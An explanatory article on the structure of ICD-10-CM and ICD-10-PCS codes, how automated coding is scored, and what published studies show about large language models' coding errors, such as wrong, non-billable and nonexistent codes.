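# Where large language models fail on medical coding: the structure of ICD codes and the evidence on errors

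## How ICD codes are built and how coding is scored

Medical coding means translating a clinical record into codes from a standard list. For example, if a doctor writes that a patient has a muscle spasm in the back, a coder reports M62.830. For diagnoses, the list is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes. Hospitals and clinics in the United States use an expanded national version, ICD-10-CM. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether large language models can take over some of this work. Several report that general-purpose models often choose wrong codes. Some attribute these errors to the models' failure to grasp how the codes are nested and assembled. To judge that explanation, readers need to know how the codes are built and how researchers determine that a code is wrong.

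### What coders do and who uses the codes

Coders read a patient's documents, pick out the conditions that the visit or stay dealt with, and look up a code for each. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), from the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) and National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), direct coders to find the term in an alphabetical index and then check the code in the tabular list, the official tree of codes. The second step is needed because the index does not always give the whole code. Federal law makes the guidelines binding.

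Coders record the clinician's diagnoses rather than making their own. The responsible clinician's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to code it, even if the findings do not meet the usual clinical criteria. If the record contradicts itself, the coder asks the clinician. For a hospital stay, one code is the principal diagnosis, the main condition behind the treatment, and the rest are secondary.

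Medicare sets a hospital's payment for each case by its group, the MS-DRG. A program assigns the group from the reported diagnosis and procedure codes and the patient's age, sex and discharge status, according to CMS's *ERRATA* to the October 2026 grouping software. Some secondary diagnoses strongly affect the grouping. For instance, the draft of CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* lists S72.001B, one kind of open hip fracture, as a major complication or comorbidity. A wrong code can therefore move a case into a higher- or lower-paid group. CMS also runs software that checks claims for coding errors, but it doesn't check them against the patient's chart, so a valid code for the wrong hip can pass.

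Besides their use in payment, ICD codes classify causes of death and the diagnoses behind hospital and emergency visits, as the New Mexico Department of Health's *About ICD Codes* describes. If coders or programs keep making the same error, counts of the diseases involved become inaccurate. *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* (Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues, 2023) also lists audit, resource planning and studies of how well treatments work as uses. It cites an estimate that coding costs the United States billions of dollars a year, which partly explains why attempts to automate it date back to the late 1990s.

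### The tree

The tabular list runs from broad chapters down to very specific conditions. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, illustrate it with the back spasm:

| Level | Code or range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chapter) | M00–M99 | Diseases of the musculoskeletal system and connective tissue |
| 2 (block) | M60–M63 | Disorders of muscles |
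| 3 (category) | M62 | Muscle disorders outside the block's other categories |
| 4 | M62.8 | Specific conditions in M62 without a four-character code of their own |
| 5 | M62.83 | Muscle spasm |
| 6 (leaf) | M62.830 | Muscle spasm of back |

Researchers use family terms for positions in this tree. A code's parent is the code directly above it, so M62.83 is the parent of M62.830 (back spasm). Siblings share a parent. RapidClaims' *M62.838 Other muscle spasm*, a vendor's copy of the official list, shows M62.831 (calf spasm) and M62.838 (other muscle spasm) alongside M62.830. Cousins share a grandparent but not a parent. M62.830 appears to have no cousins, because the other codes under M62.8, such as M62.82 (rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle), do not divide further. S72.001A, a closed fracture of the right hip, has both a sibling, S72.001B (open fracture of the same hip), and a cousin, S72.002A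 (closed fracture of the left hip).

A near miss is a wrong code that is close to the right one in the tree, but its distance from the right code can vary for the same kind of clinical error. Right knee pain (M25.561) and left knee pain (M25.562) are siblings, so confusing the sides is an error of one level. Confusing the sides of a hip fracture is an error of two levels.

Only the leaves of the tree, the codes with nothing below them, may go on a claim. A model that answers M62.83 for the back spasm has named the right disorder and produced something no hospital can bill. Nor does the length of a string show whether it is a leaf, since billable codes have anywhere from three to seven characters. Essential hypertension is complete as I10. Coronary artery dissection, the example in Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025), in *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using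 Reasoning-Based LLMs*, needs five (I25.42), and the hip fracture needs seven. (Official usage differs a little here: CMS and NCHS already call S72.001 a code, though an invalid one until it has its seventh character. In the researchers' tree it is simply a parent.)

Boyle and colleagues counted 96,000 entries in the tree, of which 73,000 were billable. The list changes every year. According to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, the version in force since October 2026 added 190 codes and dropped 30, bringing the total to 74,879. If a model's training text spans several years, it probably includes some codes that are no longer valid.

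The tabular list also contains instructions that can't be inferred from the codes or their hierarchy. Under one note, coders may not report any code under M62 together with R25.2, "cramp and spasm", which is in the separate chapter for symptoms, unless the two conditions are clearly unrelated. Other notes require coders to list the underlying disease first, or to add a second code for the bacterium causing an infection.

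### Composition, and why it is local

In some parts of ICD-10-CM single characters add a meaning of their own, a property that goes here by the name of composition. The fracture code S72.001A shows it well. RapidClaims' *S72.00 Fracture of unspecified part of neck of femur* gives the path, and the CMS code list gives the full title at the end of it:

| String so far | What the last step adds |
|---|---|
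| S72 | The bone: a fracture of the femur, or thigh bone |
| S72.0 | The site: head or neck of the femur |
| S72.00 | The site again: the neck, at a part the record does not specify |
| S72.001 | The side: right |
| S72.001A | The encounter: "initial", for a closed fracture |

In the last step, coders use "initial encounter" for as long as the patient is in active treatment, not just for the first visit, even if a new doctor has taken over. They switch to another letter once healing is under way. Fractures have more letters than most injuries, including K, M and N for a bone that has failed to knit and P, Q and R for one that has knit badly. If the record does not show whether a fracture is open or closed, the coder must treat it as closed, and so choose A rather than B for the initial encounter.

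The meaning of the sixth character varies between ICD codes. In codes for hip fractures, knee pain and hand amputations, it gives the side, with 1 for right and 2 for left. In the muscle spasm code M62.831, the 1 means the calf, and in T36.0X1 it means that a penicillin poisoning was accidental. Someone who extended the right-left pattern to muscle spasms would write M62.832, which does not exist. Strings that look like ICD codes but are missing from the list are fabricated codes.

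The meaning of the seventh character also depends on the code. For injuries it describes the encounter, but for the coma scale codes under R40.2 it records when staff took the score. A 5 marks a drug's adverse effect, as the fifth character in some codes and the sixth in others. The X in T36.0X1 is a placeholder with no meaning, while the X in X37.0, the code for a hurricane, is part of the category. Each rule is consistent within one part of the classification, so a coder or a model has to know which codes it covers.

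### Procedure codes

The United States uses a separate system, ICD-10-PCS, for hospital inpatient procedures, and it builds every code from seven characters. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-PCS Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting 2026* describes each character as an axis of classification, which carries the same type of information throughout a given range of codes. One of its examples, 0JHT3VZ, is the code for inserting an infusion pump under the skin of the trunk. The characters stand, in order, for the medical and surgical section (0), the tissue under the skin (J), insertion (H), the trunk (T), an approach through the skin (3), an infusion pump (V) and no further qualifier (Z).

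Each character has 34 possible values, so a short set of tables generates 79,258 codes for fiscal year 2027, by CMS's count. The tables also limit which values can be combined. Replacing the trunk with the leg in the example gives 0JHW3VZ, which is invalid because the row for the limbs does not include an infusion pump.

The positions in a surgical code are fixed, but the meaning of a value can depend on the characters before it. A 0 for the body part means the brain if the second character is for the central nervous system, and a bundle of nerves in the neck if it is for the peripheral nerves. In coronary bypass codes, the body part character instead holds the number of arteries the surgeon bypassed. Still, a coder who reads a surgical code from left to right always knows what kind of fact comes next, which ICD-10-CM does not guarantee.

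### How a model reads a code

A language model processes a code in chunks called tokens, not one character at a time. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these chunks before the model reads it. The tokenizer's vocabulary reflects which strings are frequent in ordinary text, where medical codes are rare. It keeps most common words as single tokens and splits unusual strings into several.

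Suppose a tokenizer groups digits in runs of up to three, as some do. It could cut S72.001A into S, 72, the point, 001 and A. The category S72, which coders treat as a unit, is now in two pieces. The piece 001 packs together three separate steps down the tree: the head or neck of the bone, the unspecified part of the neck, and the right side. For the left hip the piece would be 002, and to the model that is just another entry in its vocabulary, with nothing built in to show that the two entries agree on everything but the side. Other tokenizers cut elsewhere, so this is an illustration and not a description of any particular model. A model can also learn from its training text what 001 tends to mean after S72. Whether awkward cuts actually cause wrong codes is a matter for experiment. (Mustafa and colleagues use the word differently: their "tokens" are medical terms that a program pulled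 out of the record before the language model saw it.)

### Scoring a set of codes

Coding tests compare the codes a model proposes for a note with the codes human coders gave the same note. They usually require an exact match, so a code counts as correct only if every character is correct.

If a patient has a broken right hip, high blood pressure and a back spasm, the correct codes might be S72.001A, I10 and M62.830. A model that outputs S72.002A, I10 and R25.2 has coded the blood pressure correctly, but it has placed the fracture in the left hip and used the symptom code for cramps instead of the muscle disorder code.

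Precision is the share of the proposed codes that are correct, here one in three. Recall is the share of the correct codes that the model found, also one in three. F1 combines the two. If TP is the number of correct proposals, FP the number of surplus ones and FN the number of codes the model missed, then

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) = 2 / (2 + 2 + 2) = 1/3.

The three figures agree only because both lists have the same length. If the model had left out R25.2, its precision would have risen to 1/2 and its F1 to 2/5, while its recall would have stayed at 1/3. Leaving out a doubtful code can therefore raise the score, and a model that adds a code for every passing remark loses precision.

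Exact-match scoring penalises a code for the wrong hip as much as a symptom code from another chapter. Some studies therefore also report scores that give partial credit for near misses.

There are two ways to combine the counts from a whole test. Micro-F1 pools every proposal for every code and applies the formula once. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each code separately and averages the results, so a code with one case counts as much as a code with thousands. Suppose that in a hundred notes I10 is correct ninety times and M62.830 once, and a model always finds the first and never the second. Its micro-F1 is 180/181, or 0.99, but its macro-F1 is 0.5. For this reason, Boyle and colleagues consider macro-F1 the better guide to performance on rare codes. They report that the best specially trained classifier of the time reached a micro-F1 of 0.585 but a macro-F1 of only 0.211 on the standard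 benchmark.

Macro-F1 also depends on which codes are included in the average. For the patient with the hip fracture, five different codes appear in the two lists. I10 scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.2. Averaging over only the three correct codes gives 0.33 for the same answer. Macro-F1 figures from two studies are comparable only if both chose the codes to average in the same way.

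### MIMIC and its limits

That benchmark comes from MIMIC, a family of public data sets containing de-identified records from one Boston hospital and their ICD codes. Much of the research on automatic coding uses MIMIC-III or its successor, MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV has ICD-10 codes as well as codes from the previous revision, ICD-9, though Yuan and colleagues describe both data sets as ICD-9 data. Mustafa and colleagues drew 1,500 discharge summaries with ICD-10 codes from MIMIC-IV. Boyle and colleagues understood the terms of use to forbid sharing the records with companies such as OpenAI, so they tested their models on other data.

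A deeper problem is that the codes in MIMIC cover a patient's entire stay, in every department, while the notes cover only part of it, as Yuan and colleagues point out. The coding rules help explain why some evidence is elsewhere. CMS and NCHS let coders take certain details from staff other than the treating doctor. They give the examples of a dietitian, who often records the body mass index, a nurse, who often records the stage of a pressure ulcer, and an ambulance technician, who often records the coma score. If those records are not in the model's input, even an expert coder could not supply the codes, but each one still counts as a miss.

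This lowers recall for every system, though perhaps not equally. A classifier trained on MIMIC can learn which codes that hospital tends to report together and guess some of them without evidence in the note. A general-purpose model given only the note and a prompt hasn't learned those patterns, so some of its lower recall on MIMIC may be unrelated to the structure of codes.

The human codes used for scoring are imperfect. Mustafa and colleagues cite agreement of up to 87% between human coders who follow standard guidelines, but only on the first three characters of the principal diagnosis code.

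## Tests that match codes to descriptions

The simplest way to test a language model on ICD codes is to give it a code's description and ask for the code, or give it the code and ask for the description. The test involves no patient note and no judgement about which conditions matter, so mistakes can't come from a misread record or from missing pages, which make results on MIMIC harder to interpret. It is also less realistic, because doctors rarely write in official titles and the guidelines tell human coders to check the tabular list rather than rely on memory.

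### The Mount Sinai test

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) ran the description-to-code test on every distinct code in a year of records from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The 2014–15 records contained 7,697 codes from ICD-9-CM, which American hospitals used until October 2015. The 2022–23 records contained 15,950 codes from ICD-10-CM and 3,673 from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a separate list that clinicians use to bill for procedures.

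For each code they fetched the preferred description from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large thesaurus of medical vocabularies, and prompted the model to reply with the code. They put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (three versions of each), Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 70B over two days in December 2023. The models worked from memory, with no code list to search, no tools and no fine-tuning on pairs of codes and descriptions. These are the exact-match rates, with the November 2023 versions of the OpenAI models:

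| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Even the best model missed more than half of the codes in every coding system. GPT-4's score on ICD-10-CM did improve, from 27.5% for the March 2023 version to 33.9% for the November version. With nearly 16,000 codes tested, the margin of error is under one percentage point, so the rise is too large to be noise.

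### What the models returned instead

Soroush and colleagues looked up every wrong answer. If a code was missing from UMLS, they counted it as fabricated. If it was in UMLS but not on CMS's current billing list, they counted it as not billable, a group that takes in parent codes such as M62.83 and perhaps also some codes that CMS has retired. What remained were real, billable codes for the wrong condition. For ICD-10-CM the split looked like this:

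| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all answers | 65.8% | 81.7% | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| *Of the wrong answers:* | | | | |
| Real and billable, but for another condition | 68.8% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Not billable | 12.7% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Fabricated | 18.5% | 17.3% | 37.4% | 30.3% |

The lower three rows are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. Fabricated codes make up a slightly larger share of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3.5's, but GPT-4 made fewer errors overall. It gave a fabricated code for about 12 of every hundred descriptions, compared with about 14 for GPT-3.5.

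Converted in the same way, GPT-4's results come to roughly 34 right codes per 100 answers, 45 billable codes for something else, 8 codes that no hospital could bill and 12 that do not exist. A program that checks each answer against the official list would catch the last two groups, about 20 codes, but would miss the 45 billable codes that are wrong.

Fabricated codes were much rarer in ICD-9-CM, the older system, where they made up 2.9% of GPT-4's wrong answers. The likely reason is the format of the codes. ICD-9-CM codes have at most five characters, and a good part of the possible strings are real codes, so a small error tends to produce another real code. ICD-10-CM codes can have up to seven characters, and most of the possible strings are unused.

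To judge how serious the errors were, two physicians graded a sample of 200 codes from each coding system, comparing the description of the returned code with the original one. GPT-4 got 46 of the sampled ICD-10-CM codes wrong. By the physicians' scores, 5 of the 46 meant practically the same as the right code and another 6 were correct but too general. GPT-3.5 had a larger share of overly general answers, about 15 of its 81 errors. The two graders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so this breakdown is approximate.

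The weaker models also repeated the same codes more often. A wrong ICD-10-CM code from GPT-3.5 recurred 94 times on average, compared with 3.7 times for GPT-4. Soroush and colleagues found no pattern in which codes were repeated. Perhaps the models defaulted to certain codes when they could not match a description to a code.

### How far into the code the answers held

The study's most useful measure for understanding the role of code structure is the longest run of characters that a wrong answer shared with the right code. Here are GPT-4's figures for ICD-10-CM, with invented examples in which the right code is always S72.001A, a closed fracture of the right hip.

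| Longest correct run | Share of GPT-4's wrong answers | Example of such an answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 characters | 13.5% | S82.001A | The bone: a broken kneecap |
| 3 | 42.1% | S72.141A | The part of the femur: below the neck |
| 4 | 29.9% | S72.011A | The site within the head and neck |
| 5 | 11.6% | S72.002A | The side: left |
| 6 | 2.9% | S72.001B | The wound: an open fracture |

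If the runs of matching characters start at the first character, a run of three or more means that the model had the right category. On that assumption, the model had the right category in 86.5% of its wrong answers (42.1 + 29.9 + 11.6 + 2.9) and in about 91% of all its answers.

In the main text of the paper, Soroush and colleagues do not define where a run of matching characters has to begin. This matters because three matching characters in the middle of a code would mean much less than three at the start. Two of their remarks make it probable, though not certain, that a run begins at the first character. They say they used the measure because ICD codes become more specific with each digit, and they conclude that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro were most likely to go wrong after the first three digits.

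On that reading, GPT-4 usually first went wrong at the fourth or fifth character. These characters mostly separate the kinds and sites of a disease, and their numbering is a convention that has to be learned. For example, nothing about a fracture below the neck of the femur makes its number 1 rather than 2. The sixth and seventh characters hold most of the elements that ICD-10-CM reuses across codes, such as the side and the encounter. Only 14.5% of the wrong answers first went wrong at the sixth or seventh character.

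A model that had learned the categories but only part of the list beneath them would produce roughly this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence that the model did not understand composition. It is also less clear because many codes are too short to have a sixth or seventh character. In addition, about a third of GPT-4's wrong answers had the wrong length, so some runs of matching characters ended only because the answer had no more characters.

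### Common codes and rare ones

Soroush and colleagues drew the physicians' sample in proportion to how often the hospital used each code. On its 200 ICD-10-CM codes, GPT-4's exact-match rate was 75.5%, compared with 33.9% on the full list. The other models also scored higher on the sample, with GPT-3.5 at 59.0% compared with 18.2% on the full list, and Gemini Pro at 27.0% compared with 4.8%. The median code in the sample was used 1,735 times in the year, while the median code in the full list was used 9 times.

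The higher figure weights codes by how often they are used, much as micro-F1 does, and the lower one counts every code equally, like macro-F1, so neither alone is GPT-4's true accuracy.

An earlier version of the study, *Assessing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Generating ... Billing Codes* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2023), used 100 codes picked at random from each official CMS list, whether or not any hospital had used them. GPT-4 got 13 of the 100 ICD-10-CM codes right, compared with 34% and 76% on tests that sound like the same task. The set-up also differed in other ways, such as typing the descriptions into ChatGPT ten at a time, so the choice of codes doesn't account for the whole gap.

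The 2023 test also included ICD-10-PCS, the procedure system with its seven fixed positions. GPT-4 got none of the 100 codes right, and 61 of its answers were codes that do not exist. To write a code, a model must know the values in the tables as well as what each position stands for, and those values probably appear far less often in public text than diagnosis codes do. This could explain why GPT-4 failed even though ICD-10-PCS is the most regular of the code systems tested, and knowing the rules should have helped most there.

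Some of the composition did seem to have stuck. When GPT-4 returned a real ICD-10-CM code in the 2023 test, the letter for the encounter was nearly always right, even where the type of injury or the side was wrong. That letter recurs across thousands of injury codes with the same meaning. For procedures, GPT-4 often had the surgical approach right. (The preprint places the approach in the last character of the code, but it is the fifth.)

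In the 2024 study, Soroush and colleagues correlated exact matches with three properties of each code: how often the hospital used it, its length and the length of its description. Exact matches were more common for frequent codes, short codes and codes with short descriptions, for nearly every model and coding system. The exceptions were the length of ICD-9-CM codes for Llama 2, and the length of CPT descriptions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The strongest correlation was with frequency for ICD-9-CM and CPT, and with code length for ICD-10-CM.

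The paper's discussion nevertheless names frequency as the largest influence and attributes this to how often each code appears in the training text. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can count the codes in that text, and how often one hospital uses a code is only a proxy for how often it appears there.

The three properties also overlap. Long ICD-10-CM codes are mostly codes for injuries, which split into many variants, each with few cases and a long title, so correlations with one property at a time cannot separate their effects. Length may also matter simply because a longer code has more characters to get wrong. A model that got each character right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get 66% of four-character codes right (0.9⁴) and 48% of seven-character codes right (0.9⁷), regardless of what it understood about either.

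Soroush and colleagues also suspect the tokenizer, which splits codes without regard to their hierarchical levels. They tested each model with only one tokenizer, so they can't tell how a different one would have affected the results.

### From the code to the description

Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, instead asked eight models what a code means: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Gemini, Llama 2 70B, the small general model Mistral 7B, and two models adapted to medicine, Meditron and Medllama2. Meditron gave no usable answers to most prompts.

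The tests began with chapters, the top level of the code hierarchy. Each model received a chapter's label, such as 001–139 in ICD-9, and had to name the chapter, in this case infectious and parasitic diseases. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Medllama2 and Mistral named every diagnosis chapter correctly, while Gemini scored 0.8235 and Llama 2 scored 0.3539. On the chapters of procedure and laboratory codes, GPT-4 scored 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.9412, and no other model scored above 0.1765. Almost all the decimal scores are seventeenths (14/17, 16/17, 3/17), so each test probably had seventeen questions.

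A perfect score here is weak evidence that a model understands the hierarchy, because the list of chapters is short enough to memorize. Lee and Lindsey acknowledge that success could come from memory as easily as from understanding. Even Mistral 7B, a small model, named every diagnosis chapter, which suggests memorization.

Next they asked for the meanings of single codes, either in an ordered list from one chapter or in a random list from many. They report that the models did much better on the ordered lists and that GPT-4 did best overall. In an ordered list, each code gives a hint about its neighbours. A model that identifies two codes as sprains can guess that the one between them is also a sprain. This only works if the model treats codes with similar beginnings as related, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that models treat codes as arbitrary strings. The hints also mean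 that scores on the ordered lists overstate how well a model can interpret a code on its own.

The scoring makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Lee and Lindsey compared the model's description to the true one with BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are, with 1 for a perfect match. Medical descriptions resemble one another, so even wrong ones can score high. In the Mount Sinai test, Llama 2 got over 98% of the ICD-10-CM codes wrong and still had an average BERTScore of 0.774. GPT-4, the best model of its day, averaged 0.918, only 0.14 higher.

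Lee and Lindsey also found that some of the models identified common codes and missed rare ones, in line with the Mount Sinai results. In their examples, they describe G89.0 as chronic pain and W56.01 as being struck by a sea lion, but on the official list G89.0 is central pain syndrome and W56.01 is a dolphin bite.

In their last test, they mixed real codes with fake ones, made for instance by changing the final character, and told the models to describe only the real ones. GPT-4 scored 0.3636 for not describing the fake codes, and every other model scored 0. When asked to identify the fake codes, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each scored 0.4545 and the other models scored 0.2727 or less.

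Those scores are multiples of 1/11 (4/11, 5/11 and 3/11). The exception is Llama 2's score for picking out fakes, 0.1765, which is also its score on procedure chapters and may have been copied by mistake. With about eleven test items, GPT-4's four successes are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 65%, and a gap of four successes to none would arise by chance between two equally good models about one time in eleven.

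The example prompt that Lee and Lindsey give raises a further doubt because it presents A12.01 and A12.02 as real codes, but ICD-10-CM has no category A12. If the test's lists also presented nonexistent codes as real, a model that declined to describe those codes was right and lost nothing by declining, while a model that described them made the descriptions up.

Even a clean version of this test would measure memory more than structure. M62.832, the non-existent muscle spasm code, breaks no general rule of ICD-10-CM. It just isn't on the list. A model could understand the tree very well and still fail to notice, unless it knew exactly which numbers each branch uses. (GPT-4's answers to twenty real codes, which Lee and Lindsey print in full, bear on structure more directly than these scores do.)

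### Repeats on later models

All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. The nearest thing to a repeat is *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications* (Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea, summer 2026), which tested eight open-weight models in both directions. Anyone can download and run these models. The study used 12,542 codes from ICD-10 itself, which is much smaller than the American version and lacks most of its additions, such as the letter for the encounter.

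Llama 3.1 70B did best, returning the exact code for 31.9% of the descriptions. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, reached 19.5%, and the medical model MedGemma 27B about 7%. Most models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored under 10%, so size mattered more than medical training. Llama's score is close to GPT-4's earlier 33.9%, but this test used shorter codes and a different list, so the two scores do not show that progress has stopped.

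Lunardi and colleagues conclude that prompt style made no consistent difference. That is fair for their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 30.9% when asked to reason step by step. But the same change raised Qwen2.5 72B from 3.1% to 17.6%, which suggests that scores from a plain prompt can be far below what some models are capable of.

Lunardi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B in both directions. When given the code, it reproduced 2,131 official ICD-10 descriptions word for word, but for 1,189 of those it failed to give the code when shown the description. Strict scoring of the wording can't explain this, because the model had the wording exactly right. A model that worked codes out from rules would be expected to succeed in both directions more often. It seems more likely that the model memorized each pair in the order it appeared in the training text. Lunardi and colleagues suggest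 the same, citing earlier research that found models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

In 290 of 320 combinations of model, prompt, direction and classification, the models' wrong answers were significantly closer to the right code than random codes would be. For ICD-10, the average distance ranged from 2.9 to 4.8 steps, out of a possible 14. If a step is one move up or down the tree, siblings (codes with the same parent) are two steps apart and cousins (codes with the same grandparent but different parents) are four, so a typical error was about as far from the right code as a sibling or cousin. However, the distances varied widely within each model and did not cluster at one level. The Mount Sinai test, done two years and several model generations earlier, found roughly the same pattern of errors.

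The two studies disagree about the effect of code frequency. Lunardi and colleagues find that how often a code is used in practice only weakly predicts whether a model knows it. This may be because the international codes are less finely divided than the American ones and so include fewer obscure entries, but that is a guess.

Their results on ICD-11, the newest revision, still suggest that exposure to the codes plays some role. Llama 3.1 70B got 91 of 30,966 codes right, or 0.3%. ICD-11 covers largely the same diseases as ICD-10, so a model that can describe them has the same medical knowledge in both tests but doesn't know the new list of codes.

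Other groups have made the task easier by offering choices. Each question in *MedConceptsQA* (2024) gives a code and four descriptions to choose from. In the easy questions, the wrong options come from anywhere in the classification, so recognising the chapter is often enough. In the medium questions, they come from codes three to five steps away in the tree. For example, the description of S46.212A is a wrong option for S46.211D, and the two codes differ in the arm and the type of visit. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 6,000 of the ICD-10-CM questions.

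The average score of all the models ranged from 0.781 to 0.526 across the three levels of difficulty, where guessing would give 0.25. On the easy questions, open models with more than 40 billion parameters averaged 0.945 and the smallest models 0.414. A large model can therefore nearly always tell a code's description from three unrelated ones. Producing the code unaided is much harder, and the multiple-choice scores do not measure that ability.

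In a narrow field, models may already recall codes well enough that extra size adds little. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (2025), a German evaluation on urologists' notes, tested open models on assigning ICD-10 codes to tumour diagnoses. Models with 7 to 12 billion parameters did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B. Only the two smallest, with under 2 billion, depended on the examples in the prompt, and they did poorly when those examples came from gynaecology. Urological tumours are an easy part of the list because they fall into a few common categories, such as C61 (prostate cancer).

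Nobody appears to have published exact-match rates on the Mount Sinai description-to-code test for the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026. Newer models do have scores on Vals AI's medical billing leaderboard, *MedCode* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57% at the end of October 2026, but that is a different test. The best-documented figure for a commercial model on ICD-10-CM is still the 33.9% scored by GPT-4, a 2023 model.

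## Tests on clinical notes

Unlike a question in a lookup test, a clinical note mentions many conditions, so a model can also omit codes that the human coder reported or add codes that the coder did not. Yuan and colleagues still attribute a substantial portion of the failures on notes to near misses, but exact-match scoring can't test that claim.

### Scores that give partial credit

Yuan and colleagues therefore also compare codes one or two levels above the leaf. Prefix-1 match counts a proposed code as correct if it matches the reference code up to the level just above the leaf. It accepts right knee pain for left knee pain, because those codes are siblings, but not a fracture of the wrong hip, because those codes are cousins. Prefix-2 match goes one level higher, to S72.00 for the hip fracture, and accepts that answer too.

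A two-level allowance is more generous for short codes than for long ones. One level up from I11.9, hypertensive heart disease without heart failure, is the whole category I11. Two levels up from S72.001A is still a code for the neck of the thigh bone, so S72.141A, a fracture slightly lower in the same bone, gets no credit.

The prefix overlap ratio gives an answer more credit the deeper the path it shares with the right code. The simplest version would divide the number of shared levels by the depth of the right code. If the right code is back spasm (M62.830, six levels deep), an answer of calf spasm (M62.831) would score 5/6, and an answer of knee pain, which shares only the chapter, would score 1/6.

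Falis (2025), in *Addressing Concept Sparsity in Medical Text with Medical Ontologies*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh, imagines a patient with a heart attack and type 1 diabetes. One model codes heart failure and diabetes, and another codes alcohol dependence and diabetes. Exact match scores the two models equally, even though the first found a disease of the heart. An older remedy adds every ancestor of each code to both the predicted and the correct lists before calculating F1, so that heart failure and heart attack match at the chapter on circulatory disease. This method records whether an ancestor is present but not how many codes fall under it.

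To keep that number, Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *CoPHE*, count the codes under each ancestor. If the model proposed x codes under an ancestor and the human coders assigned y, then for that ancestor

TP = min(x, y), FP = max(x − y, 0), FN = max(y − x, 0).

Their example uses category 364 of ICD-9, which covers disorders of the iris. The model proposes 364.11, 364.21, 364.3 and 364.41, and the right codes are 364.11, 364.24 and 364.9. The three ways of scoring give:

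| Scoring | Matches (TP) | Surplus (FP) | Missed (FN) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Each ancestor added once | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Codes counted under each ancestor (CoPHE) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.63 |

The last two rows differ only at 364. Adding this ancestor once gives one match, while counting the codes under it gives min(4, 3) = 3 matches and one surplus code. The count matters most when codes are mutually exclusive. A model that codes malignant, benign and unspecified hypertension (401.0, 401.1 and 401.9) for the same patient has at least two surplus codes, and adding the ancestor 401 only once leaves them uncounted.

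Falis and colleagues rescored three classifiers trained on MIMIC-III to recognise its 50 most frequent codes. Counting the codes' ancestors in the ICD hierarchy as well raised the classifiers' F1 by 2 to 3 points and left their ranking unchanged. With so few codes to choose from, a classifier has little chance to pick a sibling of the correct code, so the small gain is weak evidence of how this scoring would affect a language model that can write any code.

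### Outpatient notes with expert codes

Yuan and colleagues wanted their own test to use notes that contain the evidence for the assigned codes, which isn't guaranteed in MIMIC. They took outpatient notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor–patient conversations with matching notes. Two experts coded each note, and arbitration settled disagreements. They used 67 of the 207 notes for training, 20 for development and 120 for testing.

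The basic prompt came from Boyle and colleagues. It told the model that it was a professional ICD-10-CM coder, fixed the output format and supplied the note. It included no code list and no coding rules. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for a selection of the models:

| Model | Exact match | Prefix-1 | Prefix-2 | Prefix overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet-3.5v2 | 43.0 | 49.6 | 53.8 | 63.7 |
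| Claude Haiku-3 | 41.6 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet-3.5v1 | 39.8 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 59.3 |
| Mistral Large | 35.8 | 42.9 | 47.3 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 35.3 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 35.0 | 38.4 | 50.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.3 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Haiku-3, a smaller and cheaper model, beats Sonnet-3.5v2 on both prefix scores, although Yuan and colleagues describe Sonnet-3.5v2 as best on every measure. With 120 notes, gaps of one or two points mean little. LLaMA's score rose 20 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters but only 3 more between 70 and 405 billion.

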